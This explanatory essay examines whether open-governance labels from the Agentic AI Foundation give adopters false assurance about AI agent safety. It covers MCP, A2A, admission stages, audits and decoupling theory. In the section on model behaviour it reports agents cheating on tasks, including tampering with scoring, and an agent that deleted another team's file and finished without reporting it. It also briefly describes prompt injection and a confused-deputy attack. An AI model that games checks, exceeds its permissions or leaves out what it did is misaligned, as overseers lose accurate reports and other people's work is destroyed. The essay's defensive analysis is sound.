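# Open-governance labels and false assurance about the safety of AI agents

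## Who governs the standards that AI agents run on, and why it could mislead

An AI agent is a program that uses a generative AI model to plan and take actions. The US standards agency NIST (2026) defines an agent system as at least one such model plus scaffolding, the software that gives the model tools. A tool can be a search engine, a customer database, a payment service or a command line. If a customer asks about a refund, a plain chatbot can only describe the refund policy, while an agent with access to the payment system may pay the refund.

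The industry has settled on a few shared standards for how AI agents reach their tools and hand work to each other. Since December 2025, the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation, has hosted several of the most widely used ones. Foundation hosting means that a nonprofit holds a project's trademarks, sets its governance rules and provides shared services. These arrangements determine who controls a standard, not whether an agent built on it is safe. A company could easily confuse the two and then spend less on protecting itself, though no known study has measured whether companies do this.

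### What the hosted projects do

The best known project is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released in November 2024. GitHub's *MCP joins the Linux Foundation* explains that without a shared protocol, five AI applications that each connect to ten internal systems need fifty separate integrations, each with its own login procedure and ways of failing. If all fifteen programs use one protocol, only fifteen implementations are needed. In MCP, the AI application is the client and each tool sits behind a server. HackerNoon's *Linux Foundation launches agentic AI group to set standards for autonomous systems* describes an agent that pulls sales records from a database, fetches support transcripts from a second system and posts an update in Slack. By the time of the transfer, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and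 establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*, MCP had more than 10,000 active public servers and its software kits were being downloaded over 97 million times a month.

Agent2Agent (A2A) covers the case where the thing at the other end is another agent. An agent's operator publishes an "agent card", a structured description of what the agent can do and how to reach it, and other agents use the card to find it and delegate tasks. Huawei uses the protocol between its phone assistant, Celia, and the agents inside individual apps, as Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) describes. The first stable version, from March 2026, added signed cards, so that the receiving side can check cryptographically who issued one. (A signature of this kind establishes identity. An agent with a perfectly valid card can still behave badly.)

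AGENTS.md is a text file that developers put in a code repository to tell coding agents how to build the project, which tests to run and which conventions to follow. OpenAI introduced the format in August 2025, and more than 60,000 open-source projects and agent frameworks had adopted it by December, according to OpenAI (2025). The file is only text for a model to read, so it can guide an agent but can't block its actions.

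The other two are working software. goose, from the payments company Block, is an agent that runs on the user's own machine, works with any language model and uses MCP to reach tools. agentgateway is a checkpoint for traffic between agents, models and tools. An operator can use it to verify credentials, restrict which tools an agent may call, cap spending and keep logs, according to the agentgateway announcement.

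### The Agentic AI Foundation

The Linux Foundation, which also hosts the Linux kernel and the cloud software Kubernetes, announced the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) on 9 December 2025. The AAIF is a directed fund, in effect a budget with its own board inside the larger nonprofit. Its founders were Anthropic, which contributed the Model Context Protocol (MCP); Block, which contributed goose; and OpenAI, which contributed AGENTS.md. Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare and Bloomberg backed it from the start.

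Those eight companies are the Platinum members of the Agentic AI Foundation, and they fill all eight places at that level. According to the foundation's dues page, a Platinum place costs $350,000 for a company that already belongs to the Linux Foundation and comes with a guaranteed seat on the governing board. Gold members pay $200,000 and elect someone to a shared seat. Silver dues range from $5,000 for a firm with under 100 employees to $75,000 for one with 5,000 or more. Approved nonprofits, universities and government bodies can join for free as Associates, but they don't get a vote.

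The governing board decides on budgets, investments, new members and new projects. Its chair, David Nalley, works for Amazon Web Services. Nalley (2026) wrote in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* that the board had also appointed a technical committee, with one representative from each Platinum member, to define the requirements for new projects and review proposals. Anyone can watch the committee's meetings. Seven working groups, including one on security and privacy and one on identity and trust, draft proposals for the board and the committee.

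"Neutral" has a fairly narrow meaning here, which is that no single company can steer the foundation. Companies that sell agents and the cloud services agents run on still hold most of the seats, as is ordinary for an industry consortium. An adopter (any organisation that builds or runs agents on a hosted standard) therefore shouldn't expect the foundation to act as an independent inspectorate.

The board also has less say over the standards than an outsider might guess. Individual projects keep full control of their technical direction and daily work. Model Context Protocol's *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) states that "for MCP little changes" and that the same maintainers would keep making decisions through the same process. The protocol itself did not change on the day of the transfer.

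Membership has grown quickly. The launch announcement from the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) names 49 members, although Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* later cited a foundation figure of "fewer than 40". On 24 February 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) added 97 more, including JPMorgan Chase and American Express, for a total of 146. EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Reaches 305 Members as Quarterly Counts Diverge* (2026) reports 247 members in mid-August and 305 on 22 October, and notes that the foundation's October announcement gives two totals for the quarter's new members, 58 and 60. Only 58 matches the increase from 247 to 305.

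The new members that the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) welcomed in October included NIST, the US standards agency, as an Associate member. NIST has no vote or board seat in that role, and joining isn't an endorsement of any project. A hurried buyer who sees NIST on the foundation's membership page might still mistake its membership for an endorsement, though this is a guess that nobody has checked.

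The list of projects also grew. agentgateway became the fourth in June 2026, and A2A followed in August. Google had launched A2A in April 2025 and then given it to the Linux Foundation, so the 2026 move was from one part of that organisation to another. Agent Router, which directs traffic between applications, models and tools, also joined. In October the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced four more projects, bringing the total to ten. Agent Skills is a format for packaging expertise that agents can load, Open Responses is a common interface to language models, OpenEnv is a framework for training environments, and OpenSandbox is a platform for running agents in isolation.

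### What open governance is for

Open governance is mainly meant to prevent control by one vendor. When a single company owns a standard, everyone who builds on it depends on that company's priorities and release dates, and might face a licence fee or a quiet change that favours the owner's products. Manik Surtani, then at Block and now the AAIF's chief technology officer, described the remedy to the outlet AI Native Dev, in comments that appear in the HackerNoon article. Committees of active maintainers make the technical decisions, regardless of who employs the maintainers, and the Linux Foundation holds the trademarks. A company that dislikes the result can copy the code and develop it separately, but it has to use another name.

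Adopters also get some continuity, since a standard backed by a foundation can outlast its inventor's interest in it. Competitors get a place to make decisions together. In January 2026, the rivals OpenAI and Anthropic released a joint extension to MCP that lets tools show interactive forms and charts inside a conversation. Nalley credits the move to neutral governance for making this possible. He chairs the board, so he has an interest in saying this, but the extension exists and several competing products support it.

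These are real benefits, and adopters are sensible to weigh them when choosing a standard, but a standard can have them without being mature. InfoQ's *OpenAI and Anthropic Donate AGENTS.md and Model Context Protocol* quotes a commenter who thought it far too early to hand over a protocol "barely a year old with so much turbulence". The commenter had a point about the turbulence, because in July 2026 MCP's maintainers released the largest revision since its launch.

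The word "safe" could mislead readers because it can refer to a company's commercial risk or to how its agents behave. GitHub ends its list of what vendor-neutral governance offers with "the safety of an open standard", and says neutral governance makes MCP "a safer bet for enterprises" at a time when AI is entering regulated work. GitHub is right if the risk is that a supplier changes the terms after a bank has spent two years building on its protocol, but neutral governance does very little to stop the bank's agent from sending customer records to a stranger. OpenAI likewise wrote that open standards "make agents safer", without giving a mechanism. The Agentic AI Foundation was more careful when A2A arrived, claiming only that hosting removes one specific category of risk, which is dependence on a single vendor's product decisions.

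An open-governance label is any public sign that a neutral foundation hosts a project: the foundation's logo, a project stage, or words such as "neutral" and "open governance". Even an accurate label can give readers false assurance about the safety of AI agents.

### What would have to be safe

Agent safety is how well a deployed agent avoids harm. It depends on at least three things, and hosting affects some of them much more than others.

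Model behaviour comes first because the model chooses the actions. NIST distinguishes several ways this can go wrong. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads (indirect prompt injection), someone can tamper with the training data, or the model can pursue the wrong objective without any attacker involved. An adopter picks its model separately from its connection standard, and changing who hosts MCP does not change the model.

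The security of connections, meaning whether the agent is connected to the intended server and whether each side has permission for what it requests, is closer to what the hosted projects do. MCP's maintainers work on this directly. Before the transfer, they had added OAuth, a widely used method for granting one program limited access to an account held with another. But Nalley, the foundation's board chair, still listed unsolved problems two and a half months after the launch. MCP lets clients and servers connect without registering with each other first, and attackers can exploit that to trick users into granting access they didn't mean to give.

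Safety also depends on what an agent is allowed to do once it is connected. In the refund example, the company could cap each payment at $50, require a person to approve anything larger, and log every call. With those limits, a fooled model on a compromised connection would do modest damage. agentgateway and OpenSandbox can help enforce such limits, but someone at the company has to install these tools and set the rules.

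The adopter is therefore responsible for most of this work. Its own controls are authentication, narrow permissions, isolation, human approval, logging and the review of third-party tools. A company can run an excellent hosted standard without using any of them.

### The argument, and where it can break

The worry about open-governance labels comes down to four premises:

1. An adopter who sees the label learns little about agent safety.
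2. Adopters take the label as evidence of safety anyway.
3. Because of that belief, they cut back their own controls or never build them.
4. More harm results than would have occurred otherwise.

The first premise rests on public documents, such as governance rules and admission criteria. The other three are claims about what people do and what happens next, and nobody has tested them directly for agent standards. GitHub's "safer bet" is evidence that a misreading is possible, but not that any reader has made it.

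Any one of the four can fail while the rest hold. The first would fail if the projects that sought out foundations were the careful, security-minded ones, or if hosting attracted more people to find and fix flaws. In either case, the label would be a decent indirect sign of safer software, even without any certification. The second would fail if engineers understood the label to be about trademarks and committees, as Surtani explains it.

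The third could fail even among adopters who are thoroughly misled. A bank's regulator may require logging and human approval whatever the bank's engineers believe about MCP, and a manager impressed by the logo may have no say over the security budget. The fourth could fail if a company dropped only controls that duplicated what its cloud provider already supplied. A cut in spending is underinvestment only if the company would have spent more had it known the true risk.

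Arguments that rely on a chain of premises like this are weaker than they feel. Someone who gives each of the four premises a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should put the chance that all four are true at about 24 percent.

Anyone looking for evidence can also easily confuse overestimation with the label effect. Overestimation is the gap between the safety an adopter believes in and measured safety, whatever the cause. The label effect is the change in belief or behaviour that the label causes, with everything else held equal. Suppose a firm thinks its agent has a 98 percent chance of getting through a year without a serious incident, when the measured figure is 90 percent. It overestimates by eight points. If the firm would have said 97 percent after seeing the same standard without the foundation's logo, the label effect is one point, and removing the logo would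 still leave an overestimate of seven points. Those seven points come from something else, perhaps the vendor's reputation or a demonstration that went well.

A nervous firm with an equally safe agent might instead estimate 80 percent without the logo and 85 percent with it. The label effect is five points, much larger than the first firm's, but the firm is still too pessimistic and the logo has moved its estimate closer to the truth. False assurance is confidence that a label produces and the evidence doesn't support, so it can't be established by a survey showing only that adopters are overconfident, or by an experiment showing only that logos raise trust.

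## What foundation hosting checks and what it leaves to adopters

The first premise is that an open-governance label gives an adopter little information about agent safety. Anyone can test this by reading what foundations and their projects publish. If the label carries information about security, those documents should describe a check that a project must pass to get or keep the label.

### How a project gets into the AAIF

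The AAIF started with two stages for active projects. Growth required successful production use "at a wide scale", and Impact required "wide-scale impact and substantial production deployments". Surtani (2026), in *Catch Them Early*, admits that the two requirements are worded almost identically. He traces them to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts Kubernetes and, like the AAIF, is part of the Linux Foundation. The CNCF began with software that the whole industry was already adopting, but most agent projects are too new to meet such requirements.

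In September 2026 the AAIF announced a lower stage, Sandbox. It now assesses projects at all three stages (Sandbox, Growth and Impact) on adoption, community and foundation commitment, with stricter requirements at each stage. To enter Sandbox, a project needs a working implementation, one named and active maintainer, and either some early outside interest or a credible case that such a project is needed. To reach Growth, it needs production use by two unaffiliated organisations, commits from at least two organisations over six months, and a written growth plan that a sponsor on the technical committee accepts. Only Impact now requires wide-scale use.

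Adoption and community requirements are decent tests of whether people want a project and whether it would survive its founder changing jobs, but they are only indirect evidence of security. Two companies could run a tool in production for six months without noticing a flaw in its login. The tool would still meet the adoption requirement, and if engineers at both companies contributed code, it would meet the community requirement too.

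Surtani says a Sandbox project gets standard infrastructure with "no funding, no marketing, no scanning", where scanning means running automated tools over the code to look for known flaws. The project gets "a home and a neutral flag, nothing more". That flag is an open-governance label, and a project can now use it before the foundation has even scanned its code. Surtani's wording suggests that the foundation does scan projects at higher stages, as a service. That would help maintainers, but outsiders can't infer a good scan result from a project's stage unless a bad result can stop it from advancing.

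Surtani's account mentions no security review at any of the three stages. Neither do the intake instructions that the Agentic AI Foundation wrote before Sandbox existed. Those instructions require a project to fill in a form, give a presentation, win the votes of more than half of all the committee's members, and get final approval from the governing board. The foundation says the committee's task is to "verify project status and health". *How to Submit your Project to the AAIF*, the foundation's guide, lists "clear governance and security practices" among the signs of a successful project. A committee member could vote against a careless project on that basis, but the guide sets no standard for those practices, so an adopter can't tell what the member looked for. The full lifecycle policy is a separate document and may add conditions that these accounts leave out.

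A Sandbox project also faces a checkpoint after six months and has twelve months to apply for Growth, after which the committee discusses archiving it. Surtani promises to publish how many projects are accepted, graduated and archived each year, and he invites readers to complain if none have been archived after two years. This process should remove projects that fail to attract users, but it wouldn't remove a popular project with bad security.

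The new stage also makes the AAIF label less informative on its own. Until September 2026, AAIF hosting implied, at least formally, that a project was widely used in production. Now a project with one maintainer can be hosted if it makes a good case, so adopters need to check a project's stage as well as whether AAIF hosts it.

### A foundation label that does carry security information

The CNCF has stages too, named Sandbox, Incubation and Graduated, and it sets security conditions for the top one. Its template for reviewers, *$PROJECT Graduation Due Diligence*, requires a project to have a clear process for reporting security problems, control who can change its code, assign people to handle reports and write an assessment of its own security. The project must also go through a third-party security review, plan and track fixes for the moderate and low findings, and have a passing badge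 from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), another Linux Foundation body.

The procedure is slow. Projects supply five to seven adopters for interviews, the oversight committee comments internally for about a week, the public has two weeks to comment, and then two thirds of the committee must vote in favour. The CNCF advises projects to allow at least three months, but says elsewhere in the same document that moving up a level can take five to fifteen months. It also wants adopters to rely on the result, and describes graduated projects as offering "a high degree of confidence" and having "comprehensive security measures".

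The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), which arranges security audits for open-source software, runs the audit programme with the CNCF. OSTIF's *CNCF Managed Audit Program Report 2025* (2025) counts 112 findings with security impact for the year:

| Severity | Findings | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Critical or high | 13 | 100% |
| Medium | 25 | 100% |
| Low or informational | 74 | 95% |

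One of the audits covered KubeVirt, which runs virtual machines on Kubernetes. The auditors reported fifteen findings, one of high severity and seven of medium severity, and produced a threat model, which describes who might attack the software and how. Since 2021 the programme has found 131 critical or high-severity issues, all since fixed, and 404 lesser ones.

Those findings are a problem for any foundation that relies on adoption as its test. The projects OSTIF lists had all reached Incubation or Graduation, so they had real users, yet auditors still found serious flaws that production use had evidently not exposed. The AAIF's Growth and Impact stages rely heavily on production use.

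The Graduated label still has limits. Auditors of Istio, which manages traffic between services, looked at a single component, and auditors of the signing project Notary looked at two new cryptographic features. A buyer who hears that a project "had an audit" would have to open the report to learn what it covered. OSTIF says it has audited 48 percent of all CNCF projects, but it lists 33 (20 graduated and 13 incubating), which is 48 percent of about 69. The CNCF hosts far more projects than that, so the percentage almost certainly leaves out the sandbox. Projects award the OpenSSF badge to themselves. *agentic-security-harness*, OpenSSF's badge entry for one such project, includes the warning that no set of practices can guarantee software free of vulnerabilities.

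OSTIF's report also has no comparison group, so it can't show that graduated projects are safer than similar projects without an audit. But the report does show that outside auditors examined particular code and that maintainers fixed nearly all the problems the auditors found, which is much more than an adopter can infer from an AAIF stage.

The AAIF could probably afford to do the same. The CNCF programme cost a little over $500,000 in 2025, about the price of one and a half AAIF Platinum memberships. The AAIF may not have done so because it is only a year old and some of its projects don't suit a code audit. AGENTS.md, for instance, contains almost nothing to audit. MCP is a specification, but auditors could review its official software development kits (SDKs), the libraries that developers build on, just as they reviewed KubeVirt.

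Other parts of the Linux Foundation fall in between. LF Networking, which hosts software for telecom networks, recommends an intake scan for basic security and licence compliance at its own Sandbox stage. LF Edge's *Stages* uses the same stage names as the AAIF, Growth and Impact, but requires a project to connect all its code repositories to the Linux Foundation's LFX Security service before it reaches Growth. The Academy Software Foundation's *Project Lifecycle* requires film-industry software to have the OpenSSF passing badge as early as Incubation.

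"Sandbox" therefore comes with a scan in one part of the Linux Foundation but not in another. An engineer who learned the term at the CNCF or LF Edge could easily assume too much about an AAIF project, though this is an untested guess. Based on the published criteria, the first premise looks right for the AAIF's label today. It would be wrong for the CNCF's Graduated stage, so it doesn't hold for all foundations.

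### What MCP's maintainers take on

A weak entry test would matter less if hosted projects managed their own security well. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a proper process for this. Its *Security Policy* lets anyone who finds a flaw report it privately. The maintainers of the affected SDK then check whether the other official SDKs have the same flaw, which they often do because they share designs. The maintainers coordinate to release fixes together, so that no SDK is still exposed when another publishes the flaw. The policy covers problems such as authentication bypasses, leaked tokens, session hijacking and one customer gaining access to another's data.

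This is a security benefit of having a shared standard. Without one, nobody would be in a position to notice that twelve of fifty home-made integrations contain the same mistake. It is harder to credit the foundation, since the same people run MCP as before. But David Soria Parra, MCP's lead maintainer at Anthropic, said in April 2026 that maintainers now hear more from enterprise users through the foundation's members. That could plausibly improve security over time.

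The policy also has a limit that adopters need to understand. MCP can connect a client to a remote server over a network, or to a local server through stdio (standard input and output), in which case the client starts the server as a program on the same computer. The server may then run with the same privileges as the client. If an employee starts an agent from an ordinary account, a local server might be able to read every file the employee can.

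MCP's maintainers don't try to protect either side from the other in this arrangement. Their reasoning is that a malicious server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run", so the damage is possible as soon as someone starts it. Reports that one local side can merely crash or stall the other are out of scope. A company that wants to confine a local server has to build the confinement itself, and the maintainers warn that "the SDK's stdio transport is not a sandbox". (A sandbox in this sense is an isolated place to run code. It has nothing to do with the AAIF stage of the same name.)

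That's a reasonable limit for a protocol, since any program a person installs on a laptop can do similar damage. But adding a local MCP server amounts to installing software from whoever wrote it, and adopters should be as suspicious of it as of any other software they install.

Adopters can find servers in the official Model Context Protocol (MCP) Registry, which is still in preview. To list a server there, a publisher must prove that it owns the name it uses, through a GitHub account, a domain record or a web challenge. The MCP project relies on others to scan the server's code for security problems, such as package registries and the catalogues that copy the MCP Registry's listings. A server listed under a company's name may therefore have serious security flaws even though its publisher has proved control of that name.

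Under Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*, the maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work, but deliberately keep buggy servers and "servers with security vulnerabilities". They tell users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation" because they have few people to moderate the registry and some content that breaks the rules may still be up. When they remove a server, they mark its entry as deleted but leave the description available, so a catalogue that copied the entry earlier has to detect the mark and act on it.

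The project's own example servers come with a similar warning. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* for their repository describes them as "educational examples" and "not … production-ready solutions". The repository doesn't accept vulnerability reports. A developer could copy one of these servers into a product, assuming that code from the protocol's maintainers must be safe.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project's *Security Best Practices* gives guidance to developers, server operators and security staff. One attack it covers is the "confused deputy", which exploits an MCP server that connects clients to an outside service using the server's own permission. An attacker who connects a malicious client to this server may obtain an authorization code that the user never properly agreed to give, because the outside service receives the request from a server it already recognizes.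 The remedy has to be in the server's code, so the guidance helps only operators who read and apply it. Step-by-step instructions for securing particular products or cloud platforms are outside the remit of the project's security group, which leaves them to the makers of those products.

### The health score

The Agentic AI Foundation's project pages also show a health score, which looks much more like a safety rating. The page for *goose*, Block's agent, gives it a score of 83, under the word "Healthy". The foundation defines the score as a measure of "overall trustworthiness" in three areas: maintainer health, security and supply chain, and development activity.

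The score partly reflects security, but it also covers maintainers and activity, and the page gives no formula and no separate figure for each area. If the three areas counted equally, a project with 95 for its maintainers, 95 for activity and 59 for security would score 83, and so would a project with 75, 75 and 99. An adopter who cares mostly about security would want to treat those two projects very differently.

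A good security component would also cover only the software project, including its code and the outside packages it depends on. It wouldn't cover how goose responds to hidden instructions in a web page. goose works with any language model, so its behaviour depends on the model each user chooses after downloading it. The other figures on the page, such as 4,280 contributors and 914 contributing organisations, measure popularity and effort.

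### What the foundation's own people say about safety

In its launch announcement, the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) called goose a "trusted environment" for agent workflows and said it provides infrastructure "to advance agentic AI safely and consistently". Nick Cooper of OpenAI said that founding the AAIF and donating AGENTS.md would help make agent development "more predictable, interoperable, and safe". The announcement doesn't explain how neutral governance would produce any of these qualities. Bloomberg's technology chief, Shawn Edwards, was more careful. He said his company would help extend MCP so that regulated financial firms could use it securely, which implies that secure use by those firms still required work.

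Four months later, MCP's maintainers gave a more sober account on a panel in New York. According to Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026), Caitie McCaffrey of Microsoft said that "no one protocol is going to solve all security challenges". Cooper, also on the panel, said that security and authentication had been among the fastest-changing parts of the specification. The maintainers described MCP as one layer, with gateways, policy systems, registries and identity controls around it.

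Clare Liguori of Amazon Web Services made the best case for MCP as a security measure. She argued that agents using MCP pass through an identifiable control point, where a company can require authentication and restrict what they do. This seems right, and it is an advantage over letting an agent type arbitrary commands. But the control point restricts agents only if the company sets rules for it.

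By October the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) was using the looser language again, introducing OpenSandbox as the project for "where agents run safely". This time "safely" refers to a specific mechanism. The foundation's *The Sandbox as an Agent Primitive* (2026) explains that a coding agent working directly on a host machine could reach files and services unrelated to its task, and that OpenSandbox gives it an isolated environment with limited access to that machine. A company that uses another AAIF project without OpenSandbox does not get that protection.

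In the same week, Smith (2026) interviewed Surtani for *AAIF Hits 10 Projects* and took two points from his answers. The first is that developers should pick a sandbox and a gateway now, without waiting for the foundation to assemble a reference design. The second is that no AAIF project yet covers identity and attestation (proof that a running program is the software it is presented as), which Smith calls the two biggest security gaps for agents. A2A's signed cards partly address identity, but they can't show that the program responding is the one described on the card.

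Readers who go beyond the press releases will therefore find the limits stated fairly clearly, often by the foundation's own staff and maintainers. This is evidence that the AAIF is not hiding them. Whether a busy buyer reads that far is a separate question, covered under the second premise.

### The same protocol with different models

Even careful work on protocols would not show an adopter how the model will behave. Gray Swan, an AI security startup, launched a public record of its own safety tests in December 2026, and one of the tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent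 should have respected. In one case an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

The cheating rate an adopter can expect on this test depends heavily on the model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives rates of 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 percent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal reports 62.8 percent for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

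An adopter could often switch between two such models and keep the same MCP servers. Every sign of foundation hosting would stay the same, but the cheating rate on this test would change by a factor of nearly eighty. AAIF membership doesn't indicate a model's cheating rate either. OpenAI and Google are both Platinum members, and the rates for Google's own models range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent.

These rates are averages over scenarios that Gray Swan wrote, so they don't predict how often an agent will cheat in a particular company's work. The software and instructions around a model will also matter. Still, these factors would need a very large effect to make models with such different rates equally safe to deploy. An adopter's own controls matter even with a good model. In the example of the store of build files, the agent's choice would have done no harm if it had lacked permission to delete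 other teams' files.

### Who checks what

Two outside bodies have described the security work left to organisations that deploy MCP. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) lists threats including improper authentication, missing access control, failure to keep input separate from instructions, and poor network isolation. The US National Security Agency advises in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) that authentication, authorization and input validation remain necessary wherever MCP is in use. It adds that these familiar measures don't adequately cover some newer risks, such as agents that call new tools on their own while running.

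The table below lists the main safety questions and who checks each one. The last column is partly a matter of judgement, since a company whose agent only searches public web pages needs less than one whose agent issues refunds.

| Safety question | Who checks it | What the adopter must do |
|---|---|---|
| Could one company take over the standard, or its maker abandon it? | The AAIF, through trademarks, governance rules and project stages | Look up the stage, and have a fallback for anything in Sandbox |
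| Does the protocol or an official SDK have a security flaw? | MCP's maintainers, once someone reports it | Follow the security advisories and install fixes quickly |
| Does the publisher of a listed server own the name it uses? | The MCP Registry | Decide whether that publisher deserves trust |
| Is the server's code safe? | Package registries and other catalogues, to varying degrees; the MCP Registry leaves scanning to them | Review or scan the code before installing it, and again after updates |
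| Could a local server damage the computer it runs on? | Nobody outside the company | Run it in isolation with few privileges, for instance in OpenSandbox |
| Is the agent at the other end genuine? | A2A's signed cards show who issued its description; no AAIF project covers attestation | Authenticate other agents and limit what they can request |
| Will hidden instructions in a document fool the agent? | Model developers and outside testers, one model at a time | Test the whole agent, and require human approval for costly actions |
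| Does the model cheat on its tasks? | Gray Swan and similar testers | Compare models before choosing, and test again after every change of model |
| Can the agent do more than its job requires? | Nobody outside the company, unless a regulator or customer asks | Grant narrow permissions, cap spending and block unneeded tools |
| Would anyone notice if it went wrong? | Nobody outside the company, unless a regulator or customer asks | Keep logs and give a named person the job of reading them |

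## Decoupling: when formal commitments and results come apart

No outside party checks several of the safety questions in the table above, even though hosted projects have charters, committees, stages and security policies. Organisational sociologists call a gap between such formal arrangements and actual practice "decoupling". Their research explains how the gap can last for years among honest people, which matters here because the AAIF's staff have been fairly open about what hosting does not cover. Most of the research concerns schools, hospitals, charities and companies with environmental labels, so applying it to agent standards is an inference.

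### Structures that earn trust

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) began by noting that researchers kept finding organisations where staff broke the rules, nobody carried out decisions, and inspections were too vague to coordinate anything. These findings didn't fit the usual explanation, that organisations have departments, job titles, programmes and written policies to coordinate their work.

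They answered that organisations also adopt structures because outsiders expect them. A society comes to see certain arrangements as the proper way to do things, and people stop asking whether those arrangements work in a particular case. The paper calls these beliefs "myths", though a myth in this sense can be true. Safety rules and a safety department make a company look responsible to insurers and courts. Without them, it looks negligent, which can cost it money whatever its accident rate. No-smoking signs protect a building's owner from a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces them. Economic forecasts can help managers win over investors although "no one may read, understand, or believe them".

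The structure that makes an organisation respectable can get in the way of its work, because general rules fit particular cases badly and different outsiders want incompatible things. Enforcing every rule would slow the organisation down, measuring the results would create a public record of its failures, and dropping the structure would lose the trust that came with it. So the organisation keeps the structure and lets staff work more or less as they see fit. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals define their job as treating patients rather than curing them, and try to ignore data on cure rates.

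Decoupling can continue because few people inspect the work closely. Inspection implies distrust, so managers delegate to professionals, overlook oddities and assume that everyone is acting in good faith. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies, trustees and governments also accept credentials at face value, since relying on a category is more stable and certain than inspecting the work.

Meyer and Rowan thought some organisations were different. When buyers can easily judge the output, they inspect it, and success often depends on efficiency. A customer can inspect a car, but it is much harder to show that a high school graduate's education was defective.

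Decoupling is much more plausible for safety than for compatibility, which is the main purpose of agent standards. A developer can find out within minutes whether MCP connects an agent to a database, and would abandon a protocol that didn't. But the same developer may not learn for a year whether the agent resists hidden instructions.

The 1977 paper presents a theory with illustrations but no original data. It also leaves open whether decoupled organisations do worse overall.

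### Rules that people ignore and rules that don't work

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, reviewed the research that followed and argued that decoupling was commonly understood too narrowly, as policy-practice decoupling, in which an organisation formally adopts a rule but doesn't follow it in daily work. They thought means-ends decoupling, in which an organisation follows a rule faithfully but the rule doesn't achieve its purpose, had become more common and more consequential.

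Suppose the company with the refund agent requires a person to approve every refund above $50. Policy-practice decoupling occurs if staff switch off the approval step at busy times. Means-ends decoupling occurs if staff review every request but see only the agent's summary, because they will then approve bad refunds whenever a fraudster has fooled the agent. An auditor who checked only whether staff follow the rule would not detect this second problem.

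Bromley and Powell also write that organisations trying to monitor activities whose link to results is unclear develop more complex internal structures, reform themselves constantly, and often divert resources from their core goals. This could happen at the refund company if its security team spent its time collecting approval records instead of narrowing the agent's permissions.

Both gaps occur in practice. Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, interviewed the leaders of 200 randomly selected charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. Ninety-three of the charities had a strategic plan or were writing their first, but what leaders called a strategic plan varied enormously. Some charities struggled or failed to put their plans into practice, and others made planning a routine that had little to do with their priorities. A funder who asked only whether a charity had a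 plan would have learned very little, and a customer who asks only whether a supplier's agents use MCP might learn similarly little.

### Why agent safety is hard to see from outside

Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, describes where means-ends gaps are most likely. His examples are voluntary social and environmental standards, such as those for fair-trade coffee and sustainable fish. He calls a field opaque if observers have trouble identifying what people do, linking it to outcomes and measuring those outcomes. He traces opacity to three conditions, all of which agent deployments meet to some degree.

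One is causal complexity, where so many factors interact that nobody can easily trace a result to its cause. When an agent sends a file to the wrong person, the cause could be the model, its instructions, a misleading tool description, a server flaw, an overly broad permission, or several of these together.

Another is practice multiplicity, meaning that adopters do things in many ways. Two companies on the same version of MCP may use different models, servers and permissions, so one company's good record is weak evidence that the other is safe.

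Wijen calls the last condition behavioural invisibility. A coffee drinker can't taste how a farm treats its workers, and a bank's customer can't see which tools the bank's AI agent may call or whether anyone reads its logs.

Agents differ from farms and fisheries because a company can record every call its agent makes and try the same attack on it a thousand times. The opacity of agent safety is therefore partly a choice, and an adopter who checks can learn more than outsiders can.

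Wijen also argues that closing one gap can widen the other. To stop members from cheating, a scheme's designers write concrete, uniform rules, back them with strong incentives and teach everyone the same best practices. But uniform rules work badly when circumstances vary. Fairtrade's ban on child labour is clear and simple, yet a critical report that Wijen quotes found many small farmers worried that enforcing it could cut families' income and therefore their children's chances of going to school.

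A foundation could make the same mistake with agents by requiring a person to approve every tool call. The rule would be easy to audit, but at a company whose agent makes 400 calls a day, that person would probably soon be approving them without reading them. A company whose agent only searches public web pages would be paying for a reviewer it hardly needed. Wijen's argument is conceptual, and he thinks designers can reduce the trade-off, for instance by writing separate rules for separate niches. The CNCF's audit of KubeVirt avoided some of the problem because the auditors worked out who might attack that particular software.

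### What decoupling is not

Decoupling differs from fraud in that it doesn't require anyone to deceive others knowingly. Meyer and Rowan describe the confidence that ceremonial structures generate as "in no way fraudulent". Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews and found that firms under identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where responses arose locally, without coordination across the firm, some were intentional and others were unplanned. The refund company's approval rule might lapse because one manager switched it off in December and nobody switched it back on. If the company knows this and still tells its insurer that a person approves every large refund, it is committing fraud.

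A claim can also be honest but narrow. If staff do approve every large refund and the approvals stop bad payments, but the agent leaks customers' addresses, the refund rule has worked and the company still has a safety problem. The MCP Registry's ownership check is also narrow. It establishes who controls a server's name, and the maintainers tell users not to infer more.

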